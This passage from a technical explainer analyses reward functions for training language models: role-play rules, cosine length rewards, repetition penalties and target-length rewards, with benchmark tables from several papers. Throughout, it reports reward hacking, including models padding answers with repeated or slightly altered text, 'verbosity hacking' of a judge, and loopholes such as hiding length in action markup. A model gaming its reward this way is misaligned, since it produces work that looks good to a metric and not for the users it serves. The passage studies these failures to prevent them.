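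M2-HER, a commercial role-playing model from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 94.79 for length and 90.23 for diversity. After reinforcement learning, KuaiRP's 8B model scored higher on both but lower on character consistency, with 86.02 compared with M2-HER's 87.82.

The lab also tested the models five times on the part of the benchmark with characters from its own game world. The next table gives the averages and standard deviations across the five runs.

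| Model and stage | Length | Diversity | Character consistency | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, fine-tuned | 77.31 ± 3.14 | 88.08 ± 1.32 | 90.92 ± 2.44 | 75.00 ± 4.42 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 98.04 ± 0.92 | 90.61 ± 1.91 | 68.75 ± 13.98 |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 81.42 ± 4.25 | 84.87 ± 3.46 | 86.78 ± 1.55 | 56.25 ± 8.84 |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 95.85 ± 1.44 | 84.67 ± 1.34 | 60.67 ± 8.68 |

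The improvements in length and diversity are several times larger than the spread between runs, so they are almost certainly real. The length score was 100 in every run, meaning that even late in a conversation the model no longer wrote the overly long replies that were the original complaint. The 4B model's consistency fell by about two points, slightly more than the spread, but it rose by about one point on the full benchmark, so there is no clear sign of harm.

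### Did the model forget more?

On the full benchmark, memory scores fell by 1.9 points in the 8B model and 5.7 in the 4B. Each conversation contains only one memory question, so these drops correspond to about 4 and 11 conversations out of 200. If the conversations are independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 4 or 5 points between two such scores.

The game-world results are inconclusive. The memory score fell from 75.00 to 68.75 in the 8B model but rose from 56.25 to 60.67 in the 4B model, even though the 4B model had the larger drop on the full benchmark. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with a set of only 16 conversations, where each conversation would count for 6.25 points. The 8B model's whole decline would then be one conversation per run.

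Another reason for caution is that the original 8B model scored 79.50 for memory in the KuaiRP evaluation but 85.50 in *TRACE Bench*. The added length instruction may explain some of the gap, but the gap is as large as the biggest drop after reinforcement learning.

The diversity rule could cause a real loss on the memory question, but only if the character had already stated the user's fact in similar words. The rule discourages a character from repeating itself, and it compares a reply only with the character's own earlier lines. Since the memory question concerns something the user said, the model can recall it once without penalty.

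Scores on questions about the novel's world also fell slightly. Fine-tuning had raised the 8B model's score from 1.90% to 38.10%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 34.29%. It also lowered the 4B model's score from 26.67% to 23.81%. The percentages fit a test of 210 questions, so the 8B model would have answered eight fewer correctly and the 4B model six fewer. Either drop could be chance, although both scores fell. Training on a reward that ignores facts could plausibly weaken the models' knowledge a little, and a short reply also has less room for a complete answer.

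### The loss of tool calling, and its repair

Game characters may also need to call tools, meaning functions in the game's software. The lab measured this ability on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test that requires a model to choose a function and fill in its arguments correctly.

| 8B model | Overall accuracy | Several calls at once | Recognizing that no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
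| Original | 24.83 | 93.00 | 79.69 |
| Fine-tuned | 12.53 | 0.50 | 8.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.55 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| After first distillation stage | 24.83 | 93.00 | 81.64 |

Fine-tuning halved overall accuracy and almost eliminated the ability to make several calls at once. Reinforcement learning did not change these scores, so the three rules did not cause the loss. The lab blames the narrow fine-tuning data for weakening the model's general abilities.

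To repair the damage, the lab used *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model evaluates each token. The teacher was the 8B model after reinforcement learning, and the student was the original 8B model, whose tool calling was still intact. Each token in the student's answer received this reward:

token reward = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

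If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is about −2.3 (using natural logarithms), and the token becomes less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero and the student barely changes. The student could therefore adopt the teacher's style in role-play without losing much elsewhere.

This stage brought the tool-calling score back to exactly 24.83. The student also scored 98.50 for length and 95.96 for diversity on the full benchmark, about the same as the teacher. This stage did not use the three rules, so the student learned this behavior from the teacher's probabilities alone.

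Knowledge of the novel's world carried over poorly, with a score of 9.52%. The student hardly ever wrote the relevant names and facts on its own, so the teacher had almost nothing to reinforce. The lab added a second stage on prompts about the game world, in which the student learned from the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, including ones it would never have written itself. The knowledge score rose to 32.86%, and the tool-calling score stayed at about 24.8.

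In one version of this stage, the lab gave less weight to tokens that came after the student's text had drifted from what the teacher was likely to write. This did not change the 8B model's knowledge score, but it raised the 4B model's from 17.14% to 20.00%.

### Scores that resemble the training rules

The diversity score is almost the same test as the diversity rule. Both split replies into sentences the same way, ignore sentences under five characters, and give full marks for a Jaccard index up to 0.4. Above 0.4, the rule fails everything, while the score falls gradually to zero at 0.6. For replies mainly in English, the KuaiRP evaluation compares pairs of words instead of characters. A higher diversity score therefore shows that the model learned to pass the rule in new conversations, but it is weak evidence that players would find those conversations more varied.

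A model can score well on diversity and still write badly. On one part of *TRACE Bench*, the small model Qwen3.5-2B scored 97.45 for diversity, higher than many far stronger models, but the judge found obvious language errors in nearly half of its replies. In KuaiRP, language quality improved along with diversity, so this failure is unlikely. However, the judge checks only for clear errors in fluency, grammar and logic, and a dull reply may contain none.

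The length score is somewhat more independent. A reply passes if it has 15 to 150 Chinese characters or 4 to 80 English words, so a model whose replies had shrunk to one word would have failed. The score also appears to count the whole reply, including actions, while the training rule counts only speech.

*TRACE Bench* combines its five scores into an overall one, with weights of 45% for character consistency, 25% for language quality, 15% for length, 10% for diversity and 5% for memory. By that formula, reinforcement learning raised the 8B model from about 87.4 to 91.1. Most of the gain came from length and diversity, which together added about 3.5 points. Language quality added about 0.5, and small declines in character consistency and memory took away about 0.2.

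None of the five scores measures whether the markup was correct. The lab set out to fix broken markup, among other faults, and made the format rule one-third of the reward, but it reports no markup error rate from before or after training.

The lab also trained with all three rules together every time and always took the minimum of their scores, so the results can't show whether the minimum did better than an average would have, or whether one rule made another harder to learn. Length would probably have improved under any reasonable combination, since the fine-tuned models already stayed within the limit most of the time.

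The stable consistency score also has limits. In a separate experiment, the lab used conversations that had exposed failures to write harder questions for the same checklist, and the original 8B model's consistency fell from 85.44 to 75.63. The KuaiRP models might also differ more from one another on harder questions, but the lab reports their results only on the ordinary test.

The lab lists as a limitation that neither the reward nor the benchmark measures whether a character is interesting, which it thinks often matters more to players than accuracy. The rules might make a character more interesting by stopping it from repeating itself, or less interesting by keeping every speech under 100 characters. Players would have to compare the models to find out.

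The method may also help newer models less. When the lab applied the same training process to Qwen3.5-9B, it did not see comparable gains, which it attributes to the model's already high character consistency and to outdated training data. This explanation concerns the whole process, so it is unclear whether the three rules alone would still help a newer model that writes too much.

### What the rules could punish or miss

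Some further problems follow from the formulas, although the lab does not report seeing them in practice.

The lab's template asks a character's creator to describe common phrases. One sample character in *TRACE Bench*, an accountant at the port of Barcelona, is supposed to say "el tema es que" ("the thing is that"). The diversity rule would usually allow this because the phrase is only part of a longer sentence. The phrase has 10 character pairs, so two sentences of 30 pairs each that shared only those 10 would have a similarity of 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. But if the catchphrase were a complete sentence, such as "The ledger never lies," its second use would score 1.0 and the whole reply would get a reward of 0. Training would then discourage the model from using a line that the profile required.

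The rule can also penalize a character for repeating useful information. Suppose a guard has said, "The gate closes at sunset," and the player later asks again. Repeating the sentence fails. "At sunset, the gate closes" also fails, with a similarity of 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85, because changing the order removes only the pairs where the two halves meet. "At sunset" alone passes at 7 ÷ 18, or 0.39. The shorter answer works here, but a character who has to repeat a name, a price or a warning may have fewer options.

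A model could get around the length limit by using action markup. A reply could contain 300 characters of gestures and scenery, followed by ten characters of speech, and still pass. The format rule might forbid some such replies. If the evaluation's length score counts the whole reply, extreme cases should also have lowered it, and the perfect scores on the game-world characters suggest that such cases were rare. Smaller shifts, such as from 20 characters of action to 60, could go unnoticed.

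The diversity rule checks only for repetition between turns of the same conversation, so a character could say the same sentence three times within one reply, or greet every player with the same joke, and still pass. The rule also doesn't compare replies with the character's profile, so a model could recite the creator's sample dialogue as long as it used each line only once per conversation.

Finally, the test becomes harder to pass as a conversation goes on, because each new sentence is compared with more old ones. If every reply has three sentences, the second reply involves 9 comparisons and the twenty-fifth involves 216. If any two sentences had a 0.1% chance of being too similar by accident, the chance of failing would rise from about 0.9% in the second reply to about 19% in the twenty-fifth. GRPO partly corrects for this, since it compares rollouts that continue the same conversation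 and are checked against the same old sentences. Within a group, though, replies with fewer sentences are more likely to pass, so training could favor them late in a conversation. A developer could limit the comparison to the last few turns, but a character could then reuse an old line after a long enough gap, much as the speakers did in 2016.

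## A length reward that caused repetition, and the penalty that stopped it

KuaiRP's length rule gives every reply under the limit the same score. Other rewards change gradually with length, and one of them taught a model to fill its answers with repeated text. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and a repetition penalty that reduced it. The researchers trained their model on mathematics, and later models that used similar penalties were also trained mainly on questions with checkable answers. The penalty matters for chat because developers have copied it widely, and several training libraries now include a version that works on any text.

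### How the cosine reward scores length

Yeo and colleagues first tried the simplest reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which they had already fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Both models' answers grew longer until many hit the length limit before reaching a result, and accuracy fell.

The researchers then designed the *cosine reward*, which depends on length as well as correctness. Right answers score higher than wrong ones. Among right answers, shorter ones score higher, to save computation. Among wrong answers, longer ones score higher, to encourage the model to think for longer when it is unlikely to succeed. The formula is:

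reward = end value + ½ × (start value − end value) × (1 + cos(π × length ÷ maximum length))

The start value is the reward at length zero, and the end value is the reward just below the maximum length. The paper's formula, read literally, swaps the two. In the main experiments, the reward for a right answer fell from +2 to +1 as length increased, and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. Any answer that reached the maximum of 14,336 tokens got −10.

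| Length (tokens) | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

With this reward, the Llama model's answer length and training accuracy were much more stable, and it did better on the test benchmarks.

When Yeo and colleagues let the reward for right answers rise with length, from 0 to 10, length grew explosively. They also found that answers became longer as the reward for right answers fell relative to that for wrong ones, which they interpret as learned risk aversion. If a very short answer earns +2 when right and −10 when wrong, its expected reward is positive only if its chance of being right is above 83%. With +10 for a right answer, the threshold falls to 50%.

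### Why padding paid

After enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

The formula explains this behavior. Going from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.71 points but raises the reward for a wrong answer by 7.07. The increase is ten times the decrease at every length below the limit. So when the chance of being right is below 10 in 11, or about 91%, extra text raises the expected reward even if it contributes nothing to the solution, unless the response hits the limit.

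Yeo and colleagues observed the same relationship during training. When accuracy was low, the cosine reward pushed length up more strongly, the model repeated itself more, and the researchers needed a stronger penalty to stop the repetition.

### The penalty, step by step

The penalty looks for exact repeats of 40 consecutive tokens, or roughly 30 English words:

1. The program gives every token in the answer a penalty of 0 and starts an empty list of sequences.
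2. It looks at the first 40 tokens.
3. If this exact sequence is already on the list, the program sets the penalty of all 40 tokens to −0.05.
4. It adds the sequence to the list, moves forward by one token and returns to step 3, until it reaches the end of the answer.

If we count words and shorten the sequences to three, the first sentence of the looping reply from earlier, "Let the tea steep. Let the tea steep. Let the tea steep," gets no penalty. Each of the eight words in the second and third sentences gets −0.05, for a total of −0.4. A word can belong to several repeated sequences, but its penalty stays at −0.05 because the program sets the value instead of adding to it.

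At the actual setting of 40 tokens, this reply is too short to trigger the penalty, and so are most phrases that ordinary writing repeats. If a model writes a 60-token passage three times in a row, the 120 tokens of the second and third copies receive a total of −6. Those tokens add at most 0.13 to a wrong answer's cosine reward, so copying the passage no longer raises the model's reward. The penalty applies only to exact matches, so a model could escape it by changing one token in every 40, for instance by numbering each copy of a short step.

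To test the penalty, Yeo and colleagues trained the Llama model twice with the cosine reward, once with the penalty and once without. As expected, the model trained with the penalty wrote shorter answers and scored higher on the benchmarks, though this compares only one run of each kind.

### Penalizing the repeated tokens

The penalty worked better on the repeated tokens themselves than as a single deduction from the whole answer's score. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily when the penalty shows where the repetition occurred.

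Standard GRPO can't do this, since it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Yeo and colleagues instead used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that calculates a separate advantage for each token:

advantage of a token = discounted sum of the rewards from that token onward − the sum that a second model predicted

The discount factor determines how much a reward affects earlier tokens. With a factor of 1, a penalty counts in full for every token before it, including those in a sensible opening that came thousands of tokens earlier. With a factor of 0.99, the penalty counts for 37% of its value 100 tokens back and less than 1% 500 tokens back.

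Yeo and colleagues gave the cosine reward and the repetition penalty separate discount factors and tried several combinations. The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of math problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2024), university-level science questions (TheoremQA) and general exam questions (MMLU-Pro).

| Cosine discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
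| Fine-tuning only | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

When the cosine reward was discounted by a factor of 0.99, the model did worse on all four tests than before reinforcement learning. The reward arrives only at the end of an answer, so discounting gave the early steps of a long solution almost no credit for a right result. The model began to give up on approaches that did not lead to an answer right away.

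The evidence for discounting the repetition penalty is weaker. Compared with no discount, a discount factor of 0.999 improved three of the four scores by 0.3 to 2.3 points. A factor of 0.99, which Yeo and colleagues used in most of their other experiments, improved only MATH-500 and lowered the other three scores by 1.2 points each.

### Phi-4-reasoning's composite reward

Microsoft used a milder version of the same idea two months later, in April 2025. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, describe a 14-billion-parameter model that they first fine-tuned on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. They then gave it 90 steps of GRPO on about 6,000 mathematics problems, which produced a second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The reward was:

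final reward = 8/13 × length-aware accuracy + 1/13 × repetition score

The weights do not add up to 1, but only their ratio of 8 to 1 matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The *length-aware accuracy* score follows a cosine curve with different limits for right and wrong answers:

- A right answer scores 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens. Its score then falls to 0.5 at the maximum of 31,744 tokens.
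- A wrong answer scores −1.0 at length zero. Its score rises to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens and stays there.

In full, with *a* and *b* both kept between 0 and 1:

right: 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + cos(π × a)), where a = (length − 25,600) ÷ 6,144

wrong: −0.5 − 0.25 × (1 + cos(π × b)), where b = length ÷ 3,702

Format errors override this score, even if the answer is right. An answer without the token that marks its end scores −0.5, and one with missing or misused tags around its reasoning scores −1.0.

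The *repetition score* looks at runs of five words, or 5-grams, that occur more than five times. It calculates two measures and takes the larger one as a negative number:

- the share of all 5-grams in the answer that occur more than five times
- the number of times the most frequent of these 5-grams occurs, divided by one-fifth of the number of words

The second measure is about 1 if the answer is a single five-word phrase repeated over and over. It can detect one very frequent phrase in otherwise varied text.

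The table works through two invented answers, a right one with 20,000 words and a wrong one with 1,500.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 28,672 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Length-aware accuracy | 0.75 | −0.718 |
| Share of 5-grams occurring more than five times | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Most frequent 5-gram ÷ one-fifth of the words | 80 ÷ 4,000 = 0.02 | 60 ÷ 300 = 0.20 |
| Repetition score | −0.03 | −0.20 |
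| Final reward | 0.459 | −0.458 |

Like the cosine reward, this formula favors longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. The preference for shorter right answers is very weak, though, since a right answer of 25,000 tokens scores the same as one of 500.

The repetition score also has too little weight to offset the reward gained from padding. If the wrong answer in the table grew to 3,702 tokens by repeating a sentence until its repetition score fell to −1, its final reward would still rise from −0.458 to −0.385. This difference is small compared with the gap between right and wrong answers, but when all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, such differences determine which ones training makes more likely.

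Abdin and colleagues do not report padding of this kind. One likely reason is that a wrong answer gains no further reward for length beyond 3,702 tokens, whereas the original cosine reward kept rising almost to the limit. The short training and strong starting model may also have helped. They did not test the reward without its repetition score, so we can't tell how much that score contributed.

Wrong answers nevertheless grew faster than right ones during training. Abdin and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which they designed to encourage more thinking after a failure. But the reward can't explain growth beyond 3,702 tokens. Part of the growth may come from the original GRPO formula, which they also used and which favors long wrong answers because it divides by answer length.

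After this training, the model's answers on the reasoning tests were about 1.5 times as long on average. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 63.1% to 78.0%, but the added length brought no overall improvement on tests of calendar planning, mazes and spatial maps. The score on the chat test Arena-Hard rose from 73.3 to 79.0, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Some of that gain could reflect the judge's preference for longer answers.

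### A penalty that was too strong

A repetition penalty can also do harm, as Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) found when they added one to HAPO, their method for shortening answers. HAPO records the shortest correct answer the model has given to each training problem. A new correct answer earns a bonus if it is shorter than this record and loses points if it is longer. Wrong answers never earn a bonus for length, so the method does not reward padding.

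Huang and colleagues calculated the fraction of tokens that belonged to repeated 3-grams and subtracted it from the reward with a weight of 1.0. They tested this penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.65% (2,066 tokens) | 79.15% (6,449) | 29.38% (14,615) |
| HAPO | 79.08% (661) | 81.05% (2,978) | 26.56% (8,171) |
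| HAPO with repetition penalty | 73.57% (404) | 73.05% (2,782) | 17.71% (6,996) |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 points. It shortened answers on MATH500 by only 7%. Huang and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong and suggest longer n-grams and a lower weight.

Three-token sequences often recur in mathematics, where a solution may carry the same expression from line to line. Long solutions contain more of these repeats than short ones, so the penalty acts partly as a second length penalty. It can also make a right answer score lower than a wrong one. Without the penalty, a right answer in HAPO always scores at least 0.3 and a wrong one at most 0. But if 40% of the tokens in a long right answer belong to repeated 3-grams, the penalty can lower its score to −0.1, below that of a short wrong answer with no repeats.

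Huang and colleagues sampled only two answers per problem, which probably made this worse. As in the earlier example, the size of the gap between two answers' rewards then has no effect in GRPO. If both answers are right, a slight difference in repetition can therefore have as much effect as the difference between right and wrong. A lower weight would help only in pairs where it changes which answer scores higher.

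### A model that collapsed without the penalty

In another project, training failed completely without a repetition penalty. *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaThink-Med, which trains models to answer easy medical questions briefly and think longer about hard ones. The method measures difficulty by how often the model is right and how uncertain its word predictions are. It gives a bonus to short correct answers on easy questions and to long wrong answers on hard ones.

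They trained Llama 3.1 8B with Yeo and colleagues' n-gram penalty and tested what happened without it. The table shows averages over six medical benchmarks.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.72% | 410 |
| AdaThink-Med without the penalty | 13.26% | 1,024 |
| AdaThink-Med with the penalty | 55.59% | 64 |

Without the penalty, the model repeated itself until it reached the 1,024-token limit and usually gave no valid answer. With the penalty, its answers were less than a sixth as long as under ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was only about one point lower.

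The bonus formula suggests how answers could keep getting longer. On a hard question, a wrong answer scores higher the longer it is relative to the recent average for hard questions. Padding raises that average, so later answers have to be even longer to earn the same bonus.

Qwen2.5 7B did not need the penalty. AdaThink-Med shortened its answers from 497 to 106 tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.99% compared with 54.74%. Rui and colleagues do not know why the two models differed, so a developer can't assume that a length reward that worked on one model is safe for another.

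The same paper compares against the cosine reward, with mixed results. It lists an accuracy of 38.10% and an average length of 974 tokens for both the Llama and Qwen models. The two rows are identical on every benchmark, so at least one is almost certainly an error. On HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, the cosine reward instead shortened answers from 527 to 200 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

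### Versions in training libraries

Developers can now use these rewards without writing the code themselves. Swift includes a cosine reward and a repetition penalty, both credited to Yeo and colleagues. maxent-grpo's *maxent_grpo.rewards* and Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* describe similar pairs.

The default values in swift and maxent-grpo are less extreme than the originals. In swift, the cosine reward for a right answer falls from 1.0 to 0.5 with length, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −0.5 to 0. Useless extra text then raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is below 50%, compared with 91% under the original values. The defaults in maxent-grpo range from 0.5 to 1.0 for right answers and from −1.0 to −0.5 for wrong ones, as in Phi-4-reasoning, and give the same 50% threshold. With either set of defaults, padding still raises the expected reward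 on hard questions, so a developer who uses the cosine reward has reason to add the repetition penalty too.

However, swift's repetition penalty gives the whole answer one score instead of marking the repeated tokens as the original does, a difference that Yeo and colleagues found important. The reply about tea gets a penalty of −0.6 at the default maximum of −1.0. The default n-gram length of three words is also far shorter than the original 40 tokens and close to the setting that lowered accuracy in HAPO. Longer n-grams or a smaller maximum penalty would be a more cautious starting point. Neither version can detect copying from earlier turns, which requires a test like KuaiRP's.

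The cosine reward is harder to apply to chat because it depends on whether an answer is correct. Fireworks AI's version accepts a correctness score such as 0.9 instead of a yes or no, so a developer could use a judge model's grade. The judge's errors would then affect the reward. If the judge gave a good answer a low grade, the model could earn a higher reward by making the answer longer.

A simpler option is the *soft overlong penalty* from DAPO, which ignores correctness and takes effect only near the length limit:

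- no penalty until the answer enters a buffer zone before the limit
- within the zone, −(tokens past the start of the zone ÷ length of the zone)
- −1 beyond the limit

With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a zone of 500, an answer of 1,500 tokens loses nothing, one of 1,750 loses 0.5, and one of 2,000 loses 1. The penalty therefore rises gradually before the cutoff, and no answer gains reward from being longer. Swift includes this penalty, and so does Hugging Face's training library TRL, according to the *TRL documentation*. It is the only form of reward shaping that NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions* supports.

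The full penalty can be too large. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as in swift's accuracy rule, a right answer at the length limit ends up with 0, the same as a short wrong one. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, uses the same formula but limits the penalty to 0.1. Its reward gives 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.9 for a right result and 0.1 for staying in the user's language. A right answer at the length limit can still earn 1.0, while a short wrong one gets at most 0.2.

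## Rewarding a target length: how-to instructions and long-form writing

A character limit like KuaiRP's gives a two-word reply the same length score as a full one. Some tasks need answers close to a target length, so their reward has to fall when an answer is shorter or longer than the target.

The target length is easiest to find when the user states it. Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained small GPT models to summarize news articles at a requested length. A separate model extracted the length limits from the request, and a rule subtracted one point for every token the summary was over or under them.

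| Request | Reward for 90 tokens | Reward for 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 tokens | −10 | 0 |
| Less than 100 tokens | 0 | −20 |
| Equal to 100 tokens | −10 | −20 |
| Between 50 and 100 tokens | 0 | −20 |

This reward is measured in tokens, so if a developer added it to a quality score between 0 and 1, the quality score would have little effect. Jie and colleagues rewarded only length, and to preserve quality they trained the model to imitate reference summaries at the same time.

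### A target taken from a reference answer

Most users don't state a length. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) takes the target from a reference answer instead. Its authors used GPT-4.1 to extract about 351,000 sets of instructions from 980,000 web pages, on subjects from cooking to property law. The policy receives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps in the reference, but not the reference itself. It has to write exactly that many steps, each a single concise sentence.

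The reward is the sum of three scores, each with a maximum of 1.

The *judge score* is 1 if a judge model finds no critical failure and 0 otherwise. A critical failure is an omission, contradiction, unneeded action or vagueness serious enough to keep the reader from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. For example, one answer explained how to sell a share in an apartment but left out the 30-day period in which the co-owners may buy it first. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts, compares each answer with the reference. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 answers.

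The *step-format score* is 1 if the steps are numbered consecutively from 1 and their number is right.

The *length score* depends on the ratio of the answer's length to the reference's length, both in tokens:

- if the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the score is 1
- otherwise, the score is exp(−5 × (distance of the ratio from 1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8)

The average reference has 97 tokens, so an answer to a typical prompt gets full marks for length between 78 and 116 tokens. At 130 tokens, the ratio is 1.34 and its distance from 1 is 0.34. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.175, so the length score is exp(−5 × 0.175), or about 0.42.

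| Answer length (tokens) | Ratio to reference | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 78 to 116 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 130 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| 149 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| 194 | 2.00 | 0.007 |

Lengthening an answer from 116 to 130 tokens therefore lowers its reward by 0.58 points. This is worthwhile only if the extra tokens raise the chance of passing the judge by more than 58 percentage points. Adding an oven temperature is still worthwhile if the answer would certainly fail without it, but adding a detail that helps only slightly is not.

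### What happened without the length score

Chang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and tested them on 7,000 other goals. The test score is the percentage of answers in which the same judge found no critical failure. They also report preliminary runs of the two Qwen models without the length score.

| Model and training | Test score | Average length (tokens) | Ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
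| Qwen3-4B, before | 30.29 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, with length score | 43.52 | 98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, without length score | 54.41 | 130 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 38.52 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, with length score | 48.62 | 97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, without length score | 67.00 | 149 | 1.53 |

The third model, Olmo 3 7B Think, improved from 27.30 to 37.89 with the length score and averaged 92 tokens. It had no comparison run without the score.

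The length score kept answers almost exactly at the reference length, although they could have been up to 20% longer without a penalty. The policy has to predict the reference length from the prompt, so aiming for the middle of the band is probably safest.

Training with the length score did no clear harm on 12 other benchmarks covering knowledge, chat, mathematics, code and logic, where the average change was between +0.06 and +1.05 points. Fine-tuning on the reference answers was less successful. It shortened the 8B model's answers from 99 to 84 tokens and lowered its test score from 35.34 to 32.45 (these runs started from a slightly lower score than the ones in the table).

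### Padding or useful detail?

Scores were higher without the length score, which Chang and colleagues call "verbosity hacking". An 8-billion-parameter model's 67.00 does look suspicious next to GPT-5's 67.99 on the same test. But GPT-5 was told to be concise, and it might also have scored higher with longer answers.

The prompt fixes the number of steps, so the extra words mostly made steps longer instead of adding new ones. In an eight-step answer, 52 extra tokens amount to six or seven per step, which is enough for an empty phrase or a useful detail such as "on high for 15 minutes". One answer about glazed nuts failed because it left out cooking times and didn't say whether to keep the lid on. The judge has instructions to ignore wordiness but fail an answer that is too vague to use, so a model could legitimately pass more often by being more specific.

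The judge also applies this standard unevenly. In a laboratory procedure for copying a ring of DNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro told the user to run "a program optimized for" the task, and the judge failed the response for giving no temperatures or times. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended "appropriate cycling conditions", which is just as vague, but the judge passed it.

The most direct evidence of padding comes from an early experiment in which Chang and colleagues rewrote instructions in more words, trying not to add information, and found that the scores could rise. This shows that the judge can reward empty words, but not how much of the 11- and 18-point differences padding explains.

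The higher scores after this training are about what one would expect from the added length. In a statistical analysis of seven models that had not been through the training, the odds of passing (passes divided by failures) rose by about 1.5% for each percentage point of length relative to the reference, after adjusting for topic, number of steps and number of resources. At that rate, the 4B model's increase in length ratio from 1.01 to 1.34 should multiply its odds by 1.015^33, or 1.63. Its odds actually rose by a factor of 1.55. For the 8B model, the predicted factor is 2.20 and the actual factor is 2.15.

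However, this relationship could reflect useful detail, because longer answers tend to contain more of it. It also depends on the reference, because a short reference raises the ratio and lists fewer requirements that an answer could miss.

Chang and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the models trained with the length score. The gains persisted but were mostly smaller. The 4B model, for instance, gained about 9 points with either judge, compared with 13 with the training judge. The researchers didn't rescore the longer answers, so this check supports the main results but doesn't settle the question of padding.

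A better test would be to have an editor remove every phrase from the long answers that adds no action, quantity, time or condition, and then have the judge score them again. If the scores stayed high, the useful details would explain the improvement, whereas a drop would suggest that the judge had rewarded padding. Human annotators could also compare the long and short answers without knowing which model wrote them. Padding probably contributed to the higher scores, but some of the extra words may have prevented real failures, and the length score would have discouraged many of those words too.

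### When the target is thousands of words

A length target can also encourage longer answers. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write essays, reports and stories that may run to thousands of words. They used real user requests without reference answers, and had another model, QwQ-32B, estimate a suitable length range for each request. If a user asks for 3,000 words, the range is 2,700 to 3,300.

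The *length score* is 1 within this range and falls in a straight line on both sides:

- too short: length ÷ lower limit
- too long: (maximum − length) ÷ (maximum − upper limit)

With an assumed maximum of 12,000 words, a 1,350-word essay scores 0.50 and a 6,000-word essay scores 0.69. The formula in *How2Everything* would give an answer at twice the reference length only 0.007. The penalty is even weaker for requests that call for short answers. If the range is 0 to 300 words, a 1,000-word answer still scores 0.94. This should have mattered little in training, since Wu and colleagues kept only requests that called for long answers.

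The *writing score* comes from a reward model for fluency, coherence and helpfulness. It does not reliably check facts.

The *format score* requires one section of thinking followed by one section with the answer, and it penalizes repeated content. Without this penalty, a model that has written 1,350 words could raise its length score from 0.50 to 1.00 by repeating every paragraph, which is much easier than writing another 1,350 words of new material. The cosine reward created the same incentive to pad, but here it applies to any text that is too short.

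The repetition penalty measures overlap in meaning, so it can catch a paragraph repeated with a few words changed, which an exact match of 40 tokens would often miss. Wu and colleagues also penalized overlapping sentences and n-grams, but the model still sometimes inserted slightly altered copies of earlier passages to reach the required length.

The model also learned to exploit the writing score. Some stories opened with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which is a form of repetition across answers. Some texts contained impressive-sounding terms that added nothing.

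### Averaging advantages instead of scores

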